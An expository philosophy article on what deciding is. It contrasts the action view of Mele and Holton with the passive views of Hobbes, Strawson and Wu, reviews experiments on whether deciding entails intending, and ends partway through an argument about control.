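# What deciding is, and why decisions are hard to define

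## What people mean by a decision

To decide is, roughly, to settle an open question, such as which job to take, whether to operate, or whether the accused did it. Philosophers, psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and lawyers all study decisions, and people talk about them every day without difficulty. They know who decided what, can often name the day, and can tell when a friend is still undecided. But when asked what has to happen for someone to have decided, they tend to disagree or have no answer.

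Specialists have no agreed definition either. After a career spent on mathematical methods for making better decisions, Powell (2026) finds it astonishing, in *What is a decision?*, that the question still has no broadly accepted answer. Bergstra (2011) observes in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* that the great majority of authors on decision making take the meaning of the phrase for granted. This neglect affects research on charts that display uncertainty. According to *defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered ai* (2023), authors in that field often give "better decision-making" as the goal, but most of their studies test how well people read data off a chart and how confident they feel about their answers, and few contain a well-defined decision.

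The people who have thought hardest about the word also apply it to different things. Powell describes walking around an Amazon warehouse looking for anything that someone could change, because he takes each such thing to be the result of a decision. He also thinks that people often decide without realising it. Bergstra refuses to work backwards like this. He thinks the fact that people evacuated a building doesn't justify talking about "the evacuation decision", because there may never have been one. Both writers know how to use the word, but they disagree about whether doing one thing when you could have done another is enough to count as deciding to do it.

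### Process, event and result

Decisions are hard to define partly because the word "decision" covers several things. Suppose Ruth has to choose between two flats. One is small, expensive and ten minutes from her work. The other is larger and cheaper, but the commute is an hour each way by train. She spends three weeks visiting them, comparing rents and asking friends what they think. On a Thursday evening she settles on the larger flat, and the next morning she writes to the agent.

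"The decision took three weeks" and "The decision came on Thursday evening" are both true here. The first refers to the process of making up her mind, and the second to the event of settling. "The agent has her decision in writing" refers to the result, the thing she settled on. These different meanings don't confuse anyone in conversation, but they cause considerable problems in theoretical writing, where one writer may be describing the three-week process and another the event on Thursday.

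Bergstra treats this as a case of "process product ambiguity", in which the same term names both a process and its outcome. He would reserve "decision" for the act or event of deciding, so that the word works like "collision", which names an event, and unlike "translation", which names what a translator produces. A decision then happens at the end of decision making and is immediately in the past, while its outcome is a piece of information that people can store. He admits that this won't always fit ordinary usage, since a "design decision" is plainly an outcome. Powell instead says that a decision is primarily a piece of information, distinct from the process that produces it. Eilon (1969), in *What is a Decision?*, was mainly interested in the process, a series of steps that starts with information and ends in a selection from several alternatives.

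Definitions of a decision differ partly because people use the word in different ways, all of which English allows. Most of the philosophical argument is about the event of deciding. The philosopher Alfred Mele, quoted in Shepherd's *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), warns against confusing this event with the deliberation that leads up to it. He also holds that the resulting intention arises in the act of deciding, not afterwards. Mele thinks of the event as momentary, while Bergstra allows that a decision may consist of several acts spread over time.

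It helps to keep the three apart because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Ruth's letter to the agent proves that there was a result. It is much weaker evidence of a moment when she settled the matter, since she might have come to take the larger flat gradually, first by letting the other viewing lapse and then by measuring for curtains. Three weeks of viewings prove that there was a process, but such a process can end without a result.

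### Deciding what to do and deciding what is the case

*Decision* (McCall 1987) uses a criminal trial to separate two kinds of decision. The jury's verdict on whether the defendant is guilty is a cognitive decision, a decision that something is the case on the evidence. After a guilty verdict, the judge sentences the defendant to twenty years, which is a practical decision, a decision about what to do. The sentence depends on the verdict, but the verdict does not determine its length.

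A cognitive decision settles what someone believes about a fact, while a practical decision settles what they intend to do. Ruth makes a cognitive decision when she decides that the agent is lying about the damp, and a practical one when she decides to take the larger flat. English usually marks the difference by using "decide *that*" for cognitive decisions and "decide *to*" for practical ones, but there are exceptions, such as "she decided that she would go", which reports a practical decision.

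When Ruth concludes that the larger flat is the better one, she makes a cognitive decision, because her conclusion is about how things stand. This is easy to miss, since the subject is practical and the conclusion may be the last thing she thinks before she commits herself. But she could reach it and still be undecided about where to live.

When philosophers of action write about deciding, they usually mean practical decisions, and the dispute over what deciding is mostly concerns these. Practical decisions vary greatly in scale. Shepherd's two opening examples are Harry Truman deciding to drop atomic bombs on Japan and the basketball player Magic Johnson deciding, with six seconds left on the clock, not to take an open shot.

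### The terms

Deliberation is thinking aimed at settling what to do, and this aim distinguishes it from mind-wandering. Shepherd imagines a creature whose thoughts arise from a random internal trigger and combine at random, and says it could only mind-wander. Ruth is deliberating when she pictures the early train in January to find out how much she would mind it, but not when she idly pictures a dinner party in the larger flat. Deliberation can also change her preferences as well as reveal them. She may care mostly about rent at first and mostly about sleep by the end. Shepherd draws here on Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who model rational choice so that an agent's own reflection can change which reasons move her, and therefore how she ranks her options.

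An agent's best judgement is her belief about which option is best. She may decide on a different option, and sometimes she has no such belief. According to lecture notes on choice from MIT OpenCourseWare, believing that an option is good enough only makes it eligible, and several options may be eligible. *The Act of Choice* adds that the judgement about what is best often comes after the choice. If so, Ruth might choose the larger flat and only later come to believe it is the best option.

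Intention is the state of being settled on a course of action. Gilbert Harman wrote that forming an intention to do something "settles in one's mind the question whether one is going to" do it (quoted in Alonso 2017, *Intending, Settling, and Relying*). A strong desire does not settle that question. Ruth may want the small flat more than anything and still be wondering whether to take it. On Thursday night she intends to take the larger one, although she has not yet done anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses such cases as "pure intending", and they are a main reason most philosophers regard intention as a mental state in its own right. A minority, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that someone who intends to do a thing is already on the way to doing it.

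A person can form an intention, which is something she does, or merely acquire one, which is just coming to have it. *The origin of intentions* (2006) gives the example of a driver who sees a tricycle in front of his car and will move it without needing to decide to. To tell the two apart, Schlosser suggests in *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness* that forming an intention is arguably an action only if some further desire or intention motivates it, such as the desire to settle the question at hand. Ruth had such a desire for three weeks, whereas the driver had no question to settle.

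Philosophers commonly assume that anyone who decides to do something thereby intends to do it. *Deciding Without Intending* (Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In one story, Mike takes a scenic road to see the sunset, knowing it will make him late for dinner. Of 53 readers, 45 said he decided to arrive late, but only 26 said he intended to. Across five such stories and 261 readers, 73% said the character made the decision and 47.5% said the character had the intention.

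The gap depends on how experimenters ask the question. An earlier experiment used a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable program that will also raise emissions. When people could say that he decided to start the program and merely *knew* about the environmental damage, 92 of 104 did. When the team asked separately about the program itself, 98 of 105 people said that he decided to start it, and 98 said that he intended to. The mismatch in these two stories concerns foreseen side effects. For a person's goal, like Ruth's flat, deciding and intending seem to go together in ordinary speech, much as philosophers suppose.

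To choose is to take one option when there was at least one other, though Bergstra thinks "choice" is too basic to define. Decisions usually involve choices, but Bergstra notes that someone can decide when the only alternative she considered was to leave the matter undecided. For example, Ruth could still have decided to take the flat if it had been the only one on the market.

A mental action, finally, is something a person does in thought, as opposed to a thought or state that merely occurs. Ruth performs a mental action when she multiplies the monthly rent by twelve, but not when the smell of the stairwell comes back to her during the sum. It is an open question whether her settling on the flat is more like the sum or the smell. The summary of the topic at PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, says that decisions seem to be mental actions, but lists whether they really are among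 the questions philosophers have asked.

### Some harder cases

Ruth's case is an easy one, with a long process, a datable event and a result in writing. Other cases lack one or more of these, or raise doubts about who or what is deciding:

- A driver on a familiar road changes lanes to pass a lorry while chatting to his passenger, and cannot afterwards remember considering it.
- A fire commander looks at a burning house and gives an order at once, without comparing it with any other.
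- A shopper takes one of two identical cans of tomatoes, having no reason to favour it over the other, which philosophers call picking.
- A woman judges that it would be best to go home to bed, and decides to stay for another drink.
- A committee talks about a hiring freeze for months, never votes, and by spring is observing one.
- A program receives a question about a price in yen and selects a currency converter from the tools available to it.

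People disagree about these cases, and so do specialists. Schlosser counts many of the small actions in driving as automatic but thinks they can still be intentional, which leaves it unclear whether the driver decided anything. Some philosophers deny that anyone can intentionally act against her own best judgement, so they have to describe the woman who stays for the drink differently. Bergstra cites one author who finds it hard to pinpoint the stage at which a committee reaches its decision, and another who insists that there is a unique moment after which nobody can take the decision again. Powell says in passing that a person or a computer can make a decision. McCall thought that, of all creatures, only human beings and perhaps the higher animals can deliberate and then decide.

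### Two questions and four accounts

Arguments about such cases mix up two questions. The first is whether, when a person decides, a distinct act of deciding occurs in addition to her deliberating and coming to have an intention. The second is whether anyone can define the concept of a decision to cover everything people count as a decision and nothing else.

Deciding could be a distinct act even if nobody can define it, since people recognise plenty of things they cannot define. Bergstra's example is the word "important", whose meaning is hard to explain to somebody who doesn't already know it. There could also be a workable definition of a decision without any such act. Powell prefers to define a decision as information that the agent controls, and a stock order that a computer places each night would fit that definition without any act of mind. So the lack of an agreed definition is not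 evidence that nothing happened on Ruth's Thursday evening, and an agreed definition might still not settle whether what happened was something she did.

There are four main accounts of practical decision. On the action view, which Shepherd finds in Mele, Harry Frankfurt, John Searle and many others, deciding is a momentary mental action of forming an intention, so Ruth did something on Thursday evening. On the passive view, which Carruthers defends in *Mental actions*, deciding is an event in which deliberation ends and the agent acquires an intention, and Ruth did nothing further to make it happen. On the construct view, there is often no separate event of deciding, and people speak of one when they explain or record what someone did, as Ruth might when a friend asks when she made up her mind. In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, a decision is the taking of an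 option, one of the alternatives open to the agent. Ruth's decision was taking the larger flat when she could have had the smaller, whatever went on in her head.

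## The view that deciding is a mental action

On Thursday evening Ruth stopped wondering which flat to take and was settled on the larger one. Many philosophers think that she did something at that moment, just as she did when she wrote to the agent the next morning. R. Jay Wallace, whom Shepherd quotes, contrasts finding that you want some chocolate cake with making a resolution to eat a piece. He thinks the difference marks "the line between the passive and the active in our psychological lives". People also hold each other responsible for what they decide. They blame or defend Truman for deciding to drop the bombs, which would be odd if the decision had just happened to him.

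This makes the action view attractive, but it doesn't tell us what the action is. The best-known answer is Alfred Mele's.

### From an open question to an intention

In *Deciding*, Mele (2003) defines deciding to do something as a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it.

The agent starts out uncertain about what to do. Being uncertain takes more than lacking certainty, since a stone lacks certainty but isn't wondering about anything. Ruth is uncertain in the relevant sense because the question of where to live is open for her. She wants things that each flat offers and can't have both flats.

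She then comes to have an intention to decide what to do. This intention is open-ended, because she intends to settle where to live but does not yet intend to settle on either flat. It keeps her booking viewings and comparing rents. Shepherd adds that it commits her to stopping at some point, typically when she finds good enough reasons for one option.

Finally she forms the intention to take the larger flat. On this view, people who say "it took me three weeks to decide" are reporting how long it was before they formed the intention. The whole sequence can be very short. In the time he held a basketball, Magic Johnson had an open question, intended to settle it, and decided.

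The action view depends on the difference between forming an intention and acquiring one. Consider a man who arrives at work and unlocks his office door, as he does every weekday. He unlocks it intentionally, and could say at once what he was doing if someone asked. But he had no question to settle, so he merely acquired the intention to unlock the door. Suppose that one morning he finds a note asking people to keep out until the paint dries, and he wonders whether to fetch his laptop anyway. If he then unlocks the door, he has probably decided to.

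So people decide less often than they act intentionally. Powell sees a decision behind everything that someone could change, and therefore counts many decisions that Mele would not. Much of what people do at work is like what the man does on ordinary mornings, when he acts intentionally without deciding to.

On the action view, deliberation can end in an intention without ending in a decision. Shepherd, drawing on Mele's earlier work, describes a case in which someone deliberates and judges that one option is best. If she has no competing motivation, she may then form the intention without doing anything further. Suppose this happened to Ruth on Thursday. She judged the larger flat better, wasn't drawn to the smaller one, and so came to intend to take the larger. She would tell her friends that she had decided, but on the action view she would only have acquired an intention. Whether she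 decided would depend on a detail of her psychology that she might be unable to report. Ordinary reports of deciding are therefore weaker evidence for the action view than they seem, though this doesn't refute it.

### What makes the act intentional

People do some things unintentionally, such as drumming their fingers without noticing. But Ruth presumably has to make a decision intentionally if she is to answer for it. Philosophers usually explain intentional action in terms of an intention behind it. Ruth writes to the agent intentionally because she intends to write to him, and this intention starts her typing and guides her until she has finished.

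It is harder to say which intention lies behind the decision itself. It would be strange for Ruth to intend to decide to take the larger flat, because if she were already set on deciding that way, she would seem to have nothing left to decide. According to Shepherd, Mele's solution is that a decision is intentional partly because the person already intends to decide *what* to do. This intention helps to cause the decision but leaves its outcome open.

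A man goes into town intending to buy his sister a present, with no idea what, and comes home with a kettle. His general intention explains why he was in the shop, but by the time he reached the till he also intended to buy that kettle. Ruth has no such intermediate intention when she decides. She goes directly from intending to settle the matter to settling it in favour of the larger flat.

Hugh McCann thinks that deciding needs no earlier intention to be intentional. It is intentional in itself, and essentially so, regardless of its relation to anything else. In a passage Shepherd quotes, McCann writes that when he decides, "I intend to decide exactly as I do". One attraction of this proposal is that the intention has the right content. McCann can say that Ruth intended the very decision she made, whereas on Mele's account her prior intention is about where to live in general.

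But McCann's intention doesn't exist before the decision, so it explains little. Whatever Ruth had decided, she would equally have intended to decide exactly that. Shepherd objects that no earlier attitude explains this intention, which makes it mysterious how she could control forming it. Mele's view also has a problem about control, because an intention merely to decide something can't guide her towards either flat, and defenders of the passive view emphasize this. But Mele's intention at least exists before the decision and helps explain it.

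Mele (2021), in a later paper also titled *Deciding*, uses ordinary decisions to argue against the principle that whoever does something intentionally intends to do it, which many people would readily accept. Ruth intentionally decides to take the larger flat, but she never intended to decide to take it. The principle is therefore false, and Mele thinks it fails in everyday cases as well as imaginary ones. He thinks some other kinds of action are counterexamples too.

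Decisions may also be peculiar in another way. When someone performs a basic action, such as raising an arm, she ordinarily tries to do it and succeeds. According to Mele, nobody ever tries to decide to do a particular thing. Ruth can try to decide where to live. She can also try to get herself to decide on the smaller flat, perhaps by going back to see it on a sunny afternoon. But on his view she never tries to decide to take it, so she can't try and fail. A critic could reasonably ask whether deciding is then an action at all. Mele still thinks it is, though he allows that decisions may be the only actual intentional actions that can occur without any relevant intention.

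Other defenders of the action view argue that some earlier intention plays a part in every decision. In their view, a person can decide to do something only if she was unsettled about whether to do it just beforehand. They argue that the question of whether to do this or that arises only for someone already committed to doing one or the other, and that being committed in this way means having an intention.

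Unlike Mele's original account, this argument doesn't require an intention *to decide*. A two-year-old who lacks the concept of a decision can't intend to make one, but she can intend to wear one or other of the two jumpers on her bed, and that intention can trigger her decision to wear the red one. This seems an improvement, since it would be strange if children had to master the concept before they could decide anything.

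The view is weakest in its claim that a decision always follows an open question. Suppose Ruth has settled on the larger flat and hasn't reconsidered. As she is about to sign the lease, she suddenly decides on the smaller one. Defenders of the claim must say either that one intention replaced another without her deciding anything, or that the question reopened for an instant. The first answer conflicts with what most people would say, which is that she decided at the last moment. The second is hard to test, because a question that reopened so briefly would be very hard to detect.

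Heeney (2024), in *Deciding Under a Description*, also discusses people who decide without considering alternatives. If his argument works, philosophers have a reason to look for an account on which the intentionality of deciding doesn't come from a prior attitude, such as a desire, that gives the agent a reason to decide. Such an account would be closer to McCann's, though philosophers would still have to say more than he does about where the intentionality comes from.

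### Choosing without knowing what is best

Even if these problems can be solved, someone might wonder why people need to perform an act of deciding, since Ruth could work out which flat is better and then take it. Richard Holton argues in *The Act of Choice* that people often can't work out what is best and have to choose anyway.

*Free Will V*, a lecture handout by Holton (2009), sets out a standard picture in which an agent deliberates, judges that an option is best, decides to take it, and acts. Holton worries about the third stage, deciding. If judging an option best already amounts to being settled on it, there is no separate act of choice. If judging and choosing are distinct, the act of choice seems to be a disadvantage, because someone who already knows what is best can only do worse by choosing something else. On this picture, it would be better if people's judgements produced their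 intentions automatically.

But Holton thinks the second stage often never happens. Finding the best option takes a lot of thought, and people have limited time and information. Sometimes they know how to rank their options but can't do it before they have to act. At other times they have little idea how to start. Ruth might know how to compare the rents and bills but need another free evening to add them up, and she might have little idea how to weigh a shorter commute against a bigger kitchen. Philosophers sometimes call such goods incommensurable, meaning that no ranking of them exists, but Holton only needs to claim that Ruth can't rank them by Thursday.

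If no objective ranking is available, telling her to go by her own preferences doesn't help, because she has no ranking of her own either. She needs a way to go from having no view about which option is best to being settled on one, and Holton thinks that is the purpose of choice. Once people have this capacity, they can also use it when they do know what is best.

A familiar objection to the claim that choice is an act is that it leads to an infinite regress. If Ruth must choose in order to act, and choosing is an act, it seems that she must first choose to choose, and so on. Holton replies that many acts, such as automatic ones, involve no choice, and that people don't usually choose to make their choices. Mele can similarly say that Ruth can acquire her intention to decide where to live when her old lease runs out, without deciding to have it.

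Holton claims that judgements about what is best often follow the choice. To support this, he discusses Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's experiments, in which people looked at a row of identical objects and tended to judge the right-hand one the best. Holton finds it more plausible that they had a brute tendency to choose that object, and then inferred from their choice that it must be better, than that they had a brute tendency to judge it best.

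That makes later judgements sound like mere rationalisation, but Holton thinks the choices of skilled people can be worth learning from. Firefighters and nurses on neonatal wards often choose well without knowing how they do it. In a handout version of *The Act of Choice*, he imagines a nurse who calls a doctor because she has unconsciously registered a pattern in a baby's skin colouring. He suspects that what moved her was too crude to be a belief, since it would have moved her even if she had known that the colouring was harmless in this baby. After calling the doctor, she might reasonably conclude that calling was the best thing to do.

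One could object that the nurse unconsciously believed all along that calling the doctor was best. Holton accepts that some cases are like that. But judging something *best* means comparing it with the alternatives, and he doubts that unconscious states are often connected well enough to a person's other beliefs to allow this comparison.

Holton ends up with a messier picture than the one he started from. An option appeals to Ruth, she imagines living there, and her judgement shifts, which strengthens or weakens the appeal, and the process repeats. He says it may therefore be vague exactly when she chose. This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Mele does, that deciding is momentary. Perhaps a momentary act can have a vague date, as going bald does, though the comparison is uncomfortable because going bald isn't momentary. Someone who accepts Holton's description of the back and forth might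 do better to say that deciding is an action that can take a while.

Holton's argument also doesn't fully establish that deciding is an action. He makes a good case that people need some way of becoming settled when they can't tell what is best, but a process that Ruth did not control could also meet that need. If she became settled on whichever flat she happened to be picturing at nine o'clock on Thursday, she would have done nothing to settle the matter. Holton relies largely on experience to argue that choice is more than this. He says people can be aware that their beliefs and desires alone do not move them to act, and that they have to choose. He concedes that this awareness could be mistaken.

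### Picking one of several identical things

People who decide without judging one option best may seem to be deciding at random, like a shopper who takes one of two identical cans of tomatoes. Ullmann-Margalit calls what the shopper does "picking" and reserves "choosing" for deciding on the basis of reasons. She thinks picking is widespread in commercialised societies, and that life in them would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

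In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a brute desire, acting on a hunch and tossing a coin. A shopper who feels drawn to the left-hand can isn't picking, because she isn't indifferent, even if she can't explain the attraction. Nor is she picking if she tosses a coin, because the coin then determines which can she takes. Stone thinks picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

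Holton distinguishes picking from choosing differently. For him, we merely pick when we know that we are using a process that is random or as good as random, and we choose when we don't know whether it is. The nurse chooses, because she can't rule out that something in her training is guiding her. The shopper merely picks, because the cans are the same and so she knows that nothing of the kind is guiding her.

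This only partly distinguishes choosing from picking. On Holton's account, the nurse and the shopper differ in what they know about the process behind their selections, but that doesn't seem to be a difference in what they do when they select. If the process happens to be random, a chooser could go through the same thing as a picker, but know less about the process.

Mele's distinction also applies to picking. Most shoppers take a can without any question arising, and they acquire the intention as the man with the key does. But some notice that they are dithering in front of the shelf and make themselves settle on one. If deciding is forming an intention in order to settle an open question, these shoppers have decided, even though they had no reason to favour that can over the one beside it. They are a rather clear example for the action view, because their beliefs and desires are evenly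 balanced and something else has to end the dithering. The dispute is again over whether they end it by an act or it ends through a slight shift in their beliefs and desires.

### Deciding against one's best judgement

If the woman who judges it best to go home can still decide to stay for another drink, then judging best and deciding are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* notes that Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denies that anyone can freely and intentionally decide against their own judgment of what is best.

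Whether he was right matters for the action view. Shepherd notes that if nobody can intentionally act against her judgement of what is best, there is some reason to give up that view. The judgement would then fix what the agent decides, and many philosophers doubt that people directly control their judgements. If the case of the woman in the bar is possible, her judgement did not fix her decision. Holton thinks the case is possible because people's capacity to choose, which they have because they so often lack a judgement about what is best, still works when they have one.

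But there are probably fewer clear cases than one might think. In the abstracts of his *Bibliography*, Holton distinguishes acting against one's best judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, from weakness of will, which he takes to be giving up one's resolutions too readily. People often show weakness of will without akrasia, because temptation tends to change their minds about what is best. At seven the woman resolves to leave at ten, but at ten, with the glass in front of her, she sincerely judges that staying would be better. She is weak-willed because she dropped her resolution too easily, but she isn't acting against the judgement she has at the time, so even a sceptic about akrasia like Socrates could accept her case.

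So the argument works only if some people still judge, as they order the drink, that they ought to go home. Many people say they have done this. Even if they are right, this shows only that their intention did not come from their judgement. It might have come from a strong desire for the drink, with no act of deciding in between.

### Do people who decide always intend?

Everything so far has assumed that someone who decides to do something has formed an intention to do it. In *Can one decide to do something without forming an intention to do it?*, McGuire (2016) argues that this is false, partly on the basis of an experiment. It used the story of the company chairman, who wants the profits but not the emissions and, after careful thought, orders the program to start. People tended to agree that the chairman decided to increase emissions, but not that he intended to.

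He had asked one group about deciding and another about intending, using only one story. Nolte and colleagues ran five more experiments to test how well the result held up. The table shows the extent to which people attributed a decision, and an intention, to bring about the side effect.

| Experiment | People | How the team asked | Decided | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, intention question first | 109 | Rate agreement from 1 to 7 | 5.43 | 4.28 |
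| 1, decision question first | 100 | Rate agreement from 1 to 7 | 5.87 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 104 | Choose the better of two descriptions | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 106 | Select every statement that applies | 57.5% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 105 | Select what he decided and intended, with the program also on offer | 41.0% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 261 | Answer yes or no, in five new stories | 73.2% | 47.5% |

In the first experiment, the same people rated both statements, with distracting questions in between. Whichever statement came first, they agreed more strongly that the chairman decided to increase emissions than that he intended to, so McGuire's result was not just a difference between two groups of people. But the order affected the ratings a good deal. Among those who saw the intention statement first, the average rating for intending was slightly above the neutral point of 4, and the median was 5, so at least half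 of them leaned towards saying that he intended to increase emissions.

The second experiment tested whether people who say the chairman decided to raise emissions might only mean that he decided to start the program, knowing it would raise them. When participants could choose to say that instead, most did, and the gap almost disappeared.

This isn't conclusive, because people had to pick the *better* description and might have thought both were true. In the third experiment, people could select as many statements as they liked, and the gap reappeared. Of the 106 people, 49 said that the chairman decided to increase emissions but did not say that he intended to. However, the list no longer mentioned starting the program, so "he decided to increase emissions" was the only statement they could select to say that he had decided something, as he obviously had.

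So in the fourth experiment people could select starting the program, increasing emissions, both or neither. The gap shrank again. Of the 105 people, 24 attributed the decision to increase emissions without the intention, and 58 attributed neither. A direct comparison still showed a difference between deciding and intending, but the difference was not significant in the full statistical model. Nolte and colleagues call these results mixed.

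The fifth experiment used new stories, including the one about Mike and the sunset. In all five, more people attributed a decision than an intention, though the size of the difference varied. In a story about a robber, 44 of 51 people attributed a decision and 27 an intention. In one about a captain, only 15 of 52 attributed a decision and 10 an intention, so most people denied both.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that, in ordinary speech, deciding to do something does not entail intending to do it. They describe people as overwhelmingly inclined to attribute a decision without an intention. In their fifth experiment, however, only 79 of the 261 people (about 30%) said that the character decided but did not intend, while 112 said that he did both.

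A bigger problem is that the gap depends on what else people can say. It was 44 percentage points when they could not mention the program, 19 when they could, and 5 when they could say that the chairman knew what would happen. The fifth experiment used different stories but returned to yes-or-no questions about the side effect, so participants had no way to answer that Mike decided to take the scenic road and knew that he would be late. It shows that the pattern isn't limited to stories about chairmen and pollution, but it does not address the worry that motivated the second experiment.

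### Whether side effects are a fair test

Even if the gap is real, it may not matter much for the action view, because all these stories are about foreseen side effects. Mele's theory is about how people become settled on a course of action, and the chairman became settled on starting the program.

Side effects still give some reason to think that a person can decide on something without intending it. The chairman had the emissions in mind while he deliberated, and they gave him a reason to refuse. He accepted them along with the profits when he settled the question, so it is natural enough to say that he decided on both. But he didn't come to intend the emissions. If the program had been clean, he would not have looked for another way to pollute. Similarly, Mike would not have circled the car park to make sure he missed the start of dinner. McGuire also thinks there are theoretical reasons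 to expect deciding and intending to diverge over certain side effects.

This counts against a definition on which "he decided to do it" and "he formed an intention to do it" are always interchangeable, but not against the existence of the act that Mele describes. A defender can say that the chairman performed a single mental action, forming an intention to start the program, and that people then described this action by a consequence he knew it would have. People describe other actions by their consequences too. If a man turns on a light and the light wakes the baby, people can say that he woke her, even if he didn't plan to. Mele could therefore keep his account of the act and give up the claim that every true description of what someone decided also describes something they intended.

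Moral judgement may also affect the answers. Holton argues that the attitudes people attribute to someone are influenced by whether that person intentionally broke or followed a norm, and that anyone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally. The chairman knowingly damaged the environment, which could make people more willing to attribute a decision to him. This can't be the whole explanation, since it ought to make them more willing to attribute an intention too. But this possible influence is a reason to prefer stories in which nobody does anything wrong.

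A fairer test would use questions about what people aim at. The five experiments included only one, about starting the program, and there participants did not separate deciding from intending. Even that result is not evidence about whether his deciding was something he did, which is what the action view claims and the passive view denies. To find out what ordinary speakers think about that, an experimenter could tell some people about the man who unlocks his office door from habit and others about the morning he finds the note, then ask both groups whether he decided to go in.

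## The view that deciding is something that happens at the end of deliberation

Most defenders of the passive view accept that Ruth's three weeks of deliberation were at least partly her own doing, but they deny that deciding on Thursday evening was a further thing she did.

### Hobbes and the last appetite

Thomas Hobbes gives an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He defines an appetite as a motion towards something and an aversion as a motion away from it. On his account, when someone deliberates, her appetites and aversions for the same thing alternate, along with hopes and fears. Ruth wants the larger kitchen, dreads the commute, and then wants the kitchen again, until she acts or gives up the idea. Hobbes calls the last appetite or aversion before that point the will.

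Hobbes does not hold the action view, even though he adds that by the will he means "the act, not the faculty, of willing". This "act" is one more appetite in the series. Ruth doesn't perform it, and she didn't perform the earlier ones either. It counts as her will only because it came last. Hobbes thought that other animals have the same alternating appetites, and concluded that they deliberate too.

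Hobbes's account easily explains the case of the woman who judges it best to go home but stays for another drink. He rejected the older definition of the will as a rational appetite, because on that definition nobody could voluntarily act against reason. The woman's last appetite is for the drink, so she stays voluntarily, against her own judgment.

Hobbes thinks deliberation continues until the person does the thing or comes to think it impossible, because until then she is still free to do it or not. On this view, Ruth would still have been deliberating when she went to bed on Thursday, but most people would say she had finished by then. Her will would be whatever appetite she had on Friday as she wrote to the agent. Modern defenders of the passive view avoid this problem by saying that deliberation ends when a person acquires an intention, which she can have long before she acts.

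*Determinism and Luck* also accuses Hobbes of making people too passive, by changing deliberation from "something I do to something I merely suffer". His successors disagree about how far to accept this criticism.

### Strawson's rational reflex

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, accepts most of this view. He thinks people do much less in thought than they suppose. If you set out to imagine a spangled pink elephant, you specify what you want and then wait for the image to arrive. Strawson compares this to darts, where throwing the dart is an action but the dart's entering the board is not a further action.

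Strawson thinks deliberation is similar. Considerations for and against occur to people automatically, and sometimes people can't stop them from occurring. People can prepare for this, for instance by concentrating on the problem or bringing their attention back when it wanders. The step from reasons to a decision feels like an action to some people, but Strawson says it is "really just reflex; distinctively rational reflex, to be sure".

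The word "rational" distinguishes Ruth's reaction to the larger flat from a knee jerk, which happens whatever the person believes. She would have reacted differently if she had found damp in the bedroom. Strawson also thinks a person's thoughts are no less her own if she didn't consciously produce them. So he can say that the decision was Ruth's and reflected her reasons, without saying that she performed it.

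Shepherd points out that Strawson allows exceptions. Strawson thinks some decisions might involve a "genuine action of positive commitment", either when the person reaches the decision or when she goes on to act. This seems a larger concession than he makes it sound. If people sometimes commit themselves by an act, we need to find out how often they do, and they may usually do so when a choice is hard.

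Strawson relies partly on his own experience of thinking, which he describes as waiting for content to come. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, suspects that Strawson's beliefs about the mind have shaped this experience. Seli cites an experiment in which two people moved a cursor around a screen together, stopping on objects. One of them secretly worked with the experimenters and forced some of the stops. The other heard the name of the object through headphones at various times. The more closely the name came before a forced stop, the more she felt she had intended to stop there. In another experiment, people read essays against free will and then pressed keys that produced tones. People usually perceive the gap between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, a tendency psychologists associate with a feeling of control. Reading the essays weakened this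 tendency.

These experiments involved bodily actions, so Seli has to assume that beliefs can affect the feeling of mental action in the same way. If they can, his point also counts against Holton, because a belief in free choice could produce the awareness of having to choose that Holton relies on, as easily as disbelief could produce Strawson's sense of waiting.

### Wu on automatic endings

Wayne Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, worries that Strawson's reasoning would rule out bodily action too. When a man reaches for a glass, he doesn't choose the exact path of his arm, the force of his grip or the order in which his muscles contract, because these are automatic. If whatever is automatic merely happens, he may not have done any part of the reaching.

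Wu's solution is that a person controls what she does in some respects and not in others, depending on what she intends. A practised pianist intends to play a certain piece, so she controls her playing of it. She doesn't intend each finger movement, so the fingering is automatic. Wu calls behaviour passive only if it is automatic in every respect.

By this standard, Ruth's deliberation is an action. She intends to work out where to live, and this intention affects which thoughts come to mind and what she does with them. But Wu assumes that nobody can intend to decide to do a particular thing, so on his view Ruth doesn't control her deciding *to take the larger flat*. He describes deciding as "just the automatic culmination of an extended action". He thinks this account leaves nothing out, because a person who deliberates properly lets reasons guide her, and once she recognises which option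 they support, she has nothing further to do.

Wu says only that he might agree with Strawson, and his own definitions make it rather hard to call the decision passive. When Ruth decided to take the larger flat, she thereby decided where to live, which she intended to do. If these were a single event, she controlled it in one respect, as the pianist controls her playing without thinking about her fingers. Wu could reply that "deciding where to live" refers to the whole three weeks and that Thursday's event was only the end of them. But then his disagreement with the action view would be partly about which of the two to call the decision.

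His remark that there is nothing further to do also seems to fit only some decisions. Suppose Ruth can't tell which flat her reasons support, as Holton thinks often happens. Recognising the force of those reasons won't settle which flat she chooses, so something else must. That could still be a reflex, but it is hard to see what would make it a distinctively rational one.

Wu has since developed his theory in a book. According to *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on the book, he now describes every intentional action as the solution to a problem of selecting among alternatives, and thinks that forming an intention solves one such problem. This makes forming an intention look more like other actions, but doesn't show that it is one, since someone might solve a selection problem without acting intentionally.

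### The control problem

Brian O'Shaughnessy, another philosopher of action, also denied that decisions are intentional actions. Shepherd thinks that O'Shaughnessy's reasons came from something like the following problem, which Shepherd regards as the best argument for the passive view:

1. A person controls an intentional action by bringing what she does into line with the content of an intention.
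2. Before she decides, the relevant intention is only an intention to decide what to do.
3. The content of that intention does not favour the option she ends up deciding on.
4. So the intention cannot guide her to that decision in particular.
5. Nothing else guides her to it either.
6. So she does not control what she decides at the moment of deciding.
7. If she does not control this, her decision is not an intentional action.

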